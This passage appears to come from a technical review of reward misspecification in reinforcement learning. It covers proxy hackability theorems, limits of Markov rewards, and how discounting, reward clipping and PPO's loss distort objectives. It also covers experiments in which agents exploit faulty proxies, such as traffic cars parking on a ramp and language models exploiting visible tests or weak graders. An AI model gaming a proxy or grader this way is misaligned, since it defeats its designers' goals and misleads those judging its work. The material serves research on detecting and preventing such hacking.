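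The pair becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. For example, suppose the robot cleans each room with a probability of 50%, then changes the probability to 60% for the attic and 30% for the kitchen. This raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear in visit frequencies. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times, with later visits discounted, that a policy takes action a in state s. Then

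J = Σ R(s, a)·f(s, a)

so the rewards are fixed weights on the frequencies. Write the true and proxy weights as vectors r₁ and r₂, leave out any part that adds the same amount to every policy, and scale both to length 1. If they point in different directions, their product r₁·r₂ is less than 1. Now shift the visit frequencies slightly in the direction r₂ − r₁. The proxy return changes in proportion to

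r₂·(r₂ − r₁) = 1 − r₁·r₂, which is positive

and the true return in proportion to

r₁·(r₂ − r₁) = r₁·r₂ − 1, which is negative.

The only remaining requirement is that some policy produces the shifted frequencies. Skalse and colleagues show that one does whenever the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that the designer can adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains such a region, so two rewards are unhackable on it only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A potential-based bonus meets this condition because it leaves the order unchanged, but a proxy that omits even a minor detail does not.

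Restricting attention to good policies doesn't fix the problem with the proxy, because the set of policies whose proxy return is within some small distance of the best still contains an open region. The set of almost deterministic policies does too.

Unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward exist when the set of policies is finite, as it is for deterministic policies in a finite environment. If the true reward changes gradually into one that reverses the order of two policies, some pair must tie before any pair changes places, because the returns of finitely many policies have gaps between them. The reward at the first tie no longer distinguishes two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward exists for every true reward, provided at least two policies in the set have different visit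 frequencies. Some infinite policy sets without an open region also allow such proxies.

Designers can't rely on instinct to tell whether a proxy is hackable. If cleaning three rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable on the deterministic policies. If the third room is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5) than for cleaning only the third.

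Skalse and colleagues infer that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable but not the claim about safety, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the true return can fall by only a millionth of a point, or if the two policies involved would never come up in training. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

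### Goals that no reward can express

The definition of hackability assumes that a true reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that for some tasks it doesn't. Their example has two states and two actions. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other policies are named the same way. The designer finds π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ equally good and π₂₂ unacceptable.

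For example, suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall whatever it does, with action 1 meaning "clean" and action 2 meaning "rest". It may rest in one of the rooms but not in both. The policies π₁₁ and π₁₂ differ only in the hall, so for them to earn the same return, cleaning and resting must give the same reward there. Likewise, for π₁₁ and π₂₁ to earn the same return, the two actions must give the same reward in the kitchen. But then resting in both rooms earns the same return as the other policies, so the unacceptable policy is also optimal.

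The designer has two options. One is to stop requiring that the acceptable policies be equally good. A reward of 1 point for cleaning in either room ranks all three acceptable policies above π₂₂, but a robot that maximises its return will then always clean. The other is to add information to the state. If the state records whether the robot rested in the previous room, a penalty for resting twice in a row expresses the task exactly.

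Abel and colleagues found that some tasks given as a ranking of policies or trajectories also have no suitable reward. They provide algorithms that efficiently find a suitable reward or report that none exists. Skalse and colleagues found that even in a two-state example, rewards could produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four deterministic policies.

If the designer wants a single deterministic policy, a reward for it always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know what to do in every state.

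Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between histories, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
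- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into A and B with the same probability doesn't change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility for every history, but the reward for a step might then depend on everything that came before. The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, rules this out. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. All five hold if and only if utility can be written as

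u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

which is a sum of Markov rewards with a discount that may vary from step to step.

The cleaning robot breaks the fifth condition. On their own, cleaning the hall and resting in the hall are equally good, so the difference between them is 0. When both follow "rest in the kitchen", the designer strictly prefers cleaning the hall, so the difference is no longer 0, but multiplying the original difference by any factor would still give 0.

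Other goals violate other conditions. A designer who considers two aims incomparable violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that stating a goal as a reward rules out incomparable and incommensurable values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

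Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer has to get the relative sizes of the values right as well as their order. Knox gives a driving example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. This order is correct, but a trip with a 10% risk of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, while the people concerned would rather stay parked. An agent that maximises expected return would accept any risk of a crash below one in six. To make it refuse a 10% risk, the designer would have to set the crash reward below −90.

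### Neural networks and limited training

The cancelling sum for potential-based bonuses holds for any policy, including one stored in a neural network. If a trained network falls 2 points short of the best return with the bonus counted, it also falls 2 points short without it. Wiewiora's account of learning speed carries over less well, because it assumes a separate estimate for every state. Adjusting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and the bonus can help or hurt in ways that his proof doesn't cover. Knox says that users of potential-based shaping often overlook its assumptions, including that the agent stores its estimates in a table. Experiments have done little to fill this gap. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies of whether the method speeds up learning used grids and other small systems, while robotics researchers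 mainly kept to ordinary shaping.

The results on which goals a reward can express don't cover whether an agent can learn from that reward, a question Abel and colleagues explicitly left for later work. Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to build a stack. A reward for the finished stack alone expressed that goal, but the arm learned nothing from it when training began from ordinary starting positions.

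The open problem for hackability is which policies training will pass through. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each misranked pair of policies by the probability that an optimiser meets it. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a way to stop climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue one. They worry more about simple behaviours that do well on the true reward and poorly on the proxy. An agent may find these early in training, which would lead the designer to trust the proxy before further training makes the agent's behaviour worse. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, so Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the optimiser's path.

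A designer can still check a particular reward by writing a bad policy by hand and scoring it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, yet two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much, which places the fault in the reward rather than the training.

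## How the training loss departs from the goal in use

The theorems on shaping and hackable proxies compare policies by their expected return under the reward the designer wrote, but practical algorithms usually optimise something slightly different. To make learning stable, engineers shrink later rewards, cap large ones, and replace the return with an approximation that an algorithm can improve in small steps. Any of these changes can make a worse behaviour score higher in training than a better one, even when the reward function describes the goal perfectly.

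### Discounting

People usually judge a finished agent by its total reward over an episode, with every step counting equally, but the algorithm works with the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) describes this mismatch as normal in applications. In its example, a set of simulated-robot tasks, researchers score the robot over 1,000 steps but usually train it with γ = 0.99. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the agent plans roughly as if only the next 100 steps mattered. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out the same mismatch in work on Atari games, where agents train on discounted rewards but papers report undiscounted scores.

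Suppose policy A earns 1 point a step for only the first 100 of 1,000 steps, while policy B earns 1 point a step for only the last 900. A's discounted return is (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ), and B's is (γ¹⁰⁰ − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ).

| Return | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | 100 | 900 |
| γ = 0.999 | 95 | 537 |
| γ = 0.99 | 63 | 37 |

At γ = 0.99, an algorithm that maximises the discounted return perfectly will choose A, although B scores nine times as much. B has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.993.

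Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, call such a threshold the critical discount factor. Above it, the policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the total reward. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a wall, but only 0.5 points per step while it stands in a puddle on the way. The best total is −6.5. Below a discount factor of about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with −11. The reward ranks the two behaviours correctly, but discounting reverses the ranking, which an observer might mistake for reward hacking.

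Sometimes discounting is part of the goal. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the examples of money that loses value over time and a process that may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. In the second example, the discounted return exactly equals the expected total reward. Otherwise, the discount factor is a setting of the algorithm, and the critical value is hard to find even for someone who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities.

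Engineers discount anyway because it keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and makes value estimates converge. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the error is guaranteed to shrink when γ is below 1, but not when there is no discounting and γ equals 1. At γ = 0.99 the largest error at least halves every 69 rounds, and at γ = 0.999 every 693.

### When a shorter horizon scores higher

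People usually defend discounting by pointing out that an agent trained on a short horizon can end up with a better undiscounted score than one trained on the full horizon, because the short horizon leaves out noise from later rewards. Suppose two policies differ only in the first 10 steps, where one earns 1 point more per step, and every reward has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted returns differ by 10 points, but the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 32 points. With γ = 0.99, the difference drops only to 9.6, while the noise drops to about 7. Without discounting, an algorithm would need about 18 times as many episodes to tell the two policies apart with the same confidence.

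Tessler and Mannor measured both effects on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it with TD3, a refinement of DDPG, at eight discount factors and always scored it by its total undiscounted reward over at most 1,000 steps. The figures are averages over five seeds, using the policy that seemed best in each run. The last column shows results for their method, reward tweaking, which learns a replacement reward.

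| γ | Effective horizon | TD3 | TD3 with reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole episode | 1,474 | 1,331 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

Training on the exact quantity used for scoring gave less than half the score of training with a discount factor of 0.99. Shortening the horizon further lowered the score much more abruptly, by almost 80% when the horizon went from 100 steps to 33.

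In other experiments too, a discount factor of 0.99 was often safer than a value closer to 1. Tang and colleagues found that PPO generally did worse at 0.999, even though that value matches the 1,000-step evaluation. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared 0.99 with 0.999 for DDPG, TD3, PPO and SAC, another actor-critic method, in simulated-robot tasks that don't end. Overall, the algorithms did much worse at 0.999, except on Swimmer, where TD3 and SAC earned about eight times as much per step and PPO earned 68% more. Even on Swimmer, DDPG earned 89% less. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusted the settings of an evolutionary search as it ran, larger discount factors also made learning less stable and the resulting search slower.

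*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the problem in a chain of nine states. Each step left loses 1 point. Each step right gains up to about 2 points, increasing as the agent moves right, and reaching the right-hand end adds another 9. After 5,000 steps of training, agents with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 did best, while those with 0.95 did poorly. Walking straight to the right is still the best policy at 0.95, so the fault was in the learning. Above about 0.98, the objective is also wrong, because an agent with no time limit would do better by pacing near the right-hand end than by finishing, as in the corridor with a bonus for each forward step. A designer who thinks of an undiscounted return as the neutral choice could miss this.

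Which effect matters more depends mostly on when an action's consequences arrive. If good and bad actions differ in reward within 1/(1 − γ) steps, a longer horizon adds mainly noise, and the shorter one should work better, especially when data are scarce or a neural network estimates the returns. If the agent has to give up reward now for a later reward beyond the horizon, as in policy B, no amount of data will correct the preference for the wrong policy. Noise isn't always the limiting factor, since the undiscounted totals of policies A and B differ by 800 points, which is easy to detect.

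An engineer can test for short-sightedness and unstable learning by training at several discount factors and scoring every run by its undiscounted total reward. A score that rises with the discount factor is a sign of short-sightedness, and one that falls is a sign of unstable learning. The best discount factor for one task may not be the best for another.

### Correcting the reward or the estimate

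Tessler and Mannor keep the short horizon and change the reward to compensate. In theory this is always possible for episodes of known length, because dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discount exactly. But with γ = 0.99, the thousandth reward would be multiplied by about 23,000, which brings back all the noise that discounting removed.

They therefore learn a replacement reward from comparisons. The program takes pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour, checks which earned more undiscounted reward, and adjusts the replacement reward so that it gives the same stretch the higher discounted return. The agent trains on this learned reward, while the researchers still score the agent with the original one.

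The Hopper results help separate the two causes of failure. At γ = 0.98, the replacement reward raised the score from 1,912 to 2,996 with the same algorithm, which suggests that short-sightedness caused most of the earlier shortfall. At γ = 1 it didn't help, which is what one would expect if unstable learning is the problem there. The gain at γ = 0.99 is smaller than the spread between runs, so five seeds are too few to tell whether it is real.

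Tang and colleagues correct the estimated return instead. They start from the estimate at a low discount factor γ and add terms that bring it closer to the estimate at a higher one, γ′. The first added term treats the short-horizon value of each future state as if it were a reward:

(γ′ − γ) × expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹·V(s_t), over t = 1, 2, 3, …

If every step earns 1 point, the value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ′ = 0.999. Starting from 100, the first term adds 90 and each later term adds 90% of the one before, so the estimates run 100, 190, 271 and so on towards 1,000. Stopping the sum early gives an intermediate horizon with less noise than the full one. In tests with five seeds per task, PPO with only the first term, given a small weight, generally learned faster or reached a higher score than PPO at either 0.99 or 0.999. The weight needed careful tuning, so the method replaces one sensitive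 setting with another.

### Maximising average reward

Some researchers drop the discount factor and maximise the long-run average reward per step:

average reward = limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1))/T as T grows

Dewanto and Gallagher argue that average reward per step is closer to how people score agents. When every episode has the same length, the average over an episode ranks policies the same way as the total. If policies A and B average 0.1 and 0.9 points per step, B ranks higher.

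The average-reward criterion suits tasks in which the agent keeps returning to the same situations, such as controlling a machine that runs indefinitely. Rewards that occur only once do not affect the long-run average. If an episode ends in a state that gives zero reward forever, every policy has an average of zero, even one that collected a thousand points first. Dewanto and Gallagher avoid this by adding a step that returns the agent to the start, so that the episodes repeat.

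That repair can change the goal too. Suppose one policy earns 10 points in a 5-step episode, counting the reset, and another earns 20 points in 20 steps. Maximising average reward per step favours the first policy, which earns 2 points per step while the second earns 1. This is right for a robot that should pack as many boxes as possible in a day, but wrong for an agent that people will judge by its score per game.

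Average-reward methods also lose the convergence guarantee that discounting provides, and the simplest algorithm may never converge. But they avoid the extra computation caused by a horizon that is longer than necessary. *EVAL* (2025) proposes an average-reward method and compares it with a discounted form of Q-learning. Low values of the discount factor γ reduced the reward the agent earned. Raising γ increased the reward up to a point that depended on how quickly the agent's behaviour settles into its long-run pattern. Beyond that point the reward rose little, while the computation required kept growing in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

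### Reward clipping

Clipping deals with the size of rewards. It replaces each reward r by

r_clipped = max(−1, min(1, r))

so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1.

The practice comes from Atari research, where one set of training settings has to work for many games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. Networks are sensitive to such differences. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out that doubling the values a network has to predict doubles both its errors and the weights in its last layer. The changes to the earlier layers are proportional to the product of the two, so they quadruple. Experiments on other tasks have found that reward scale can determine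 whether an algorithm learns at all.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative ones to −1 during training, then tested the agents on the real scores. This let the researchers use the same learning rate for every game. They warned that the change could hurt performance, because the agent couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

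Suppose one policy collects ten rewards of 1 point and another collects two rewards of 100 points. Their totals are 10 and 200 before clipping, but 10 and 2 after it, so the algorithm learns the policy that scores a twentieth as much. When all rewards are at least 1, the clipped total is the number of rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, in which eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points but counts as 1 after clipping, the same as eating a dot.

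Clipping works well on most Atari games despite this. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many of the games reward a player who keeps collecting points, whatever their size. It also notes that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve and limits the score an agent can reach in others. In Bowling, clipping presumably gives the agent the same reward for knocking down one pin as for ten.

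Engineers can control the scale of the training targets without discarding the sizes of the rewards. Pop-Art, a method by van Hasselt and colleagues, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the network's prediction targets to (Y − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets Y. Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. The objective therefore doesn't change. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that Pop-Art can replace reward clipping on Atari without lowering overall performance.

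Another method compresses returns with a function that grows slowly. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is a small number. Leaving out the last term, a return of 10 becomes 2.3 and a return of 200 becomes 13.2, so the better policy stays ahead. The order can still change when chance is involved. A 10% chance of 200 points is worth 20 on average, but its compressed value averages 1.3, less than the 2.3 for a certain 10 points. An agent trained on the compressed values would take the certain 10.

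Hessel and colleagues replaced reward clipping, a fixed discount factor and several other design choices common in Atari agents with components that adapt during training. The new agent stayed competitive on Atari and did much better than the Atari-tuned version on 28 control tasks, without further tuning. This suggests that the old choices were partly fitted to Atari. Because several of them changed together, the gain on the control tasks doesn't measure the harm done by clipping alone.

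### The surrogate loss of PPO

PPO's loss is further from the return. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. It also computes the ratio ρ of the action's probability under the changed policy to its probability under the policy that gathered the data. PPO then maximises the average of

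min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. The training loss is this average with the sign reversed, usually with some extra terms.

Clipping is meant to allow several updates on each batch of experience without moving the policy too far from the one that collected the data. Suppose a good action had a probability of 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 brings ρ, the ratio of the new probability to the old, to 1.2, and raising it further does not increase the objective. For a bad action with the same starting probability, the objective stops increasing once the probability falls to 0.4. If an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the full penalty, so later updates can still correct the mistake.

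As with the simpler policy-gradient loss, a low value doesn't mean that the agent performs well. At the start of each round ρ is 1 for every action, so the objective equals the average advantage, which is about zero however good or bad the policy is. The loss also favours gradual change over a quick jump to a better behaviour. If an action with a 1% chance solves the task, the loss gives no incentive to raise that chance above 1.2% in that round. Getting from 1% to 50% at this rate takes 22 rounds, and the agent has to try the action again in each of them.

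The limit applies to single actions and only loosely controls overall behaviour. If 50 actions in a row each go from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, the sequence becomes about 9,000 times as likely. The agent may then spend its time in states that were rare in the batch, where its advantage estimates are poor. The limit isn't strict even for one action, because the same network sets every action's probability, and an update meant for one action can push another past its limit.

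PPO and related methods usually depart from the formula in one more way. The exact gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of the action at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would get a weight of 0.007, so the agent would hardly learn from the later part of an episode. Tang and colleagues point out that standard code omits this factor. They show that the resulting update is one part of the gradient of the undiscounted return. This part includes how the policy affects the short-horizon value of the states it visits, but not how the policy affects which states it visits.

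Leaving out the factor therefore gives late decisions proper weight but doesn't make the agent look further ahead. The choice between policies A and B at the first step still depends on estimates of 63 and 37. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that such updates still reach the best discounted return when the policy stores separate probabilities for each state. For other policies, such as neural networks, it only bounds the error, and the bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

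Weighting all actions equally also causes a lesser problem near the time limit. An action at step 990 can affect only the last few scored rewards, yet PPO gives it as much weight as an action at step 10. Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of late actions and generally got better results than with standard PPO. Telling the agent the current time step also helped in some tasks but was unstable in others.

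These distortions can add up, because PPO calculates its advantages from rewards that the engineer may already have discounted and clipped. Training methods for language models change the loss further by normalising rewards within groups of answers and penalising drift from an earlier model.

### The gap between formalism and implementation

Castro argues that this is a general weakness in how researchers report their work. They define an algorithm for a Markov decision process and then run code on a benchmark without stating exactly how the two correspond. Two groups can therefore use the same algorithm and game but train their agents on different problems.

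One of Castro's examples is software that ends the training episode when a player with several lives loses one. All later rewards then count as zero, so the agent treats losing a life as the end of the game and can't learn that giving up a life is sometimes worthwhile. The widely used libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3 do this by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Castro trained DQN both ways with five seeds and found that the choice can change the scores considerably. A researcher who compares algorithms from different libraries may therefore be measuring the effect of this setting.

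Castro accepts that it may be desirable to score agents without a discount even when they were trained with one, because this works as a kind of test and lets people compare agents trained with different values of γ. He asks researchers to report the training and evaluation discount factors separately, and to use the same evaluation factor for every algorithm they compare. Without a fixed evaluation factor, two agents trained with different values of γ can each be optimal under their own γ, and nobody can say which is better.

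## Controlled experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards

Case reports rarely show how far an agent fell short of the goal, because the designer never defined a numerical measure of it. In a simulator, researchers can measure the shortfall by writing two rewards. They train the agent on a deliberately faulty one, the proxy, and score its behaviour with the other, the true reward, which the agent never receives. They can then change one feature of the agent and see how both rewards change.

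### Nine faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used this design in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules each day. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

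The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards containing three kinds of error. All three occur in the traffic task, where the true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration.

- Wrong weights: the proxy measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, for instance by penalising acceleration too little.
- Wrong concept: the proxy measures something else in place of the goal, such as the cars' average speed instead of their average commute time.
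- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or period, such as speed near the merge only. A city that monitored only its highways could push congestion onto local streets.

The table shows what happened to the true reward as the policy's network grew.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Error | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
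| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No | No |
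| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and the fall was abrupt in four of them. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four with a wrong concept. The researchers chose how wrong to make the weights, so these counts don't show that wrong weights are a safer mistake. The categories also overlap, because ignoring political cost counts here as a wrong concept but amounts to giving that cost a weight of zero.

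### What more capable agents did

Pan and colleagues mainly varied capability through the width and depth of the agent's networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. They then checked the result in three other ways:

- They trained the Riverraid agent for longer. With the proxy that underpenalised jerky movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.
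- They let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- They tested more of the simulated population for COVID, so that the agent had better information. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result conflicts with the table, where the same proxy does no harm. Longer training exposed the proxy's fault but a larger network didn't, so a proxy that works when capability is increased in one way may fail when it is increased in another.

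The clearest failure came from a traffic task in which cars join a highway from a ramp and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks parked the self-driving cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed while lengthening the average commute. In an example with invented speeds, 20 cars each have to travel 1,000 metres. If they all average 20 metres per second, the average commute is 50 seconds. If one car stands still and the other 19 average 24 metres per second, the average speed rises to 22.8. Those 19 cars need only 42 seconds each, but if the parked car is still waiting after 300 seconds, the average commute is 55 seconds and growing. This happens because a parked car can lower the average speed only by its own share, while its commute can grow without limit.

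In the COVID task, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which helped both health and the economy. The proxy omitted the political damage from imposing rules when the public could see no reason for them.

Greater skill raised the real game score in the Riverraid task that rewarded survival without shooting. Larger networks flew better, stayed alive longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points.

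Later studies of language models also found that greater capability doesn't always make reward hacking worse. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never closed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, but the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9% in the mildest condition. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models did better by a trusted standard, but their exploitation of a weak grader grew at about the same rate as in smaller models. These results may differ from the traffic agent's partly because a language model can read a task description and work out what the designer meant, while the traffic agent had no information about the goal except the proxy.

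### Abrupt changes and how to detect them

In the four abrupt cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Merging and blocking the ramp are separate strategies with few intermediate ones, so the policy plausibly switches as soon as it can block well enough to get more proxy reward. A designer who tested several small networks would see steady improvement and no warning of the switch.

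Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy without access to the true reward. Each detector measured how much a policy's choice of actions differed from that of a trusted policy of moderate quality. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 50% of the time. The best detector for the COVID task scored 88% there, but only 57% on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

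### Why a correlated proxy can still fail

Designers cannot reliably prevent these failures by checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes per policy and found it positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. It was negative only when average speed replaced commute time at the merge. A correlation measured on one policy covers only the situations that policy visits, and training can lead the agent into different ones.

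In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This standard is looser than that of Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy hackable if it misranks any pair of policies.

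They trained agents in three of the same simulators, with five seeds each, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward in the tomato grid is also given for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants look watered. The figures are median true rewards.

| Policy | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 | 5.86 |
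| Trained on the proxy | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 | 2.35 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 | 8.54 |

In every task, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone made the agent perform much worse than the base policy.

To keep the agent close to the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the proxy return:

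proxy return − λ·√χ²

Here χ² compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each combination of state and action. It equals (new frequency ÷ base frequency) − 1, averaged over the new policy's visits. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a combination that the base policy visits 0.1% of the time, that combination alone adds 0.1 × (100 − 1) = 9.9 to χ². The penalty therefore discourages the agent from combinations that the base policy rarely visits, where nobody has checked the proxy.

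Limiting only the difference in actions worked less well, and in the COVID and glucose tasks it did not meaningfully improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes each action, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This may also explain why detectors that compare actions miss some bad policies.

The penalised results are probably somewhat better than a designer would get in practice, because they use the best of several penalty strengths for each task, and a designer without the true reward couldn't tell which strength was best. In the COVID task, the penalty also prevented most of the possible gain, since it keeps the agent close to a mediocre base policy.

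### Inverse reward design

Another approach makes the agent less certain that its reward is right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. This evidence is good for the environments in which the designer tested the reward, and poor for anything those environments didn't contain. Singh and colleagues had looked for the best reward to give a limited agent, whereas this paper deals with a designer who makes mistakes.

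Suppose the true reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. Let φ be the average feature counts that a robot collects when it follows a given proxy in the training environment, such as six squares of dirt and none of grass. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour there:

P(proxy | w) = exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards, and at β = 0 the proxy is no evidence at all. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

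P(w | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | w)·P(w)

In a small invented example, the training map contains dirt and grass but no lava. The robot can reach its target by crossing six squares of dirt, or by taking a shortcut across two squares of dirt and two of grass. The designer had only two possible proxy rewards to choose from, one for each route, and chose the one that avoids the grass. Three candidates for the true reward start out equally likely, and β = 1.

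| Candidate weights | Value of the dirt route | Value of the short cut | P(proxy given w) | P(w given proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −3, lava −10 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Dirt −1, grass −3, lava 0 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Dirt −1, grass −1, lava 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 6% |

The proxy is strong evidence that the designer dislikes grass, but it can't distinguish between the top two candidates, which differ only on lava, because neither route crosses lava. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

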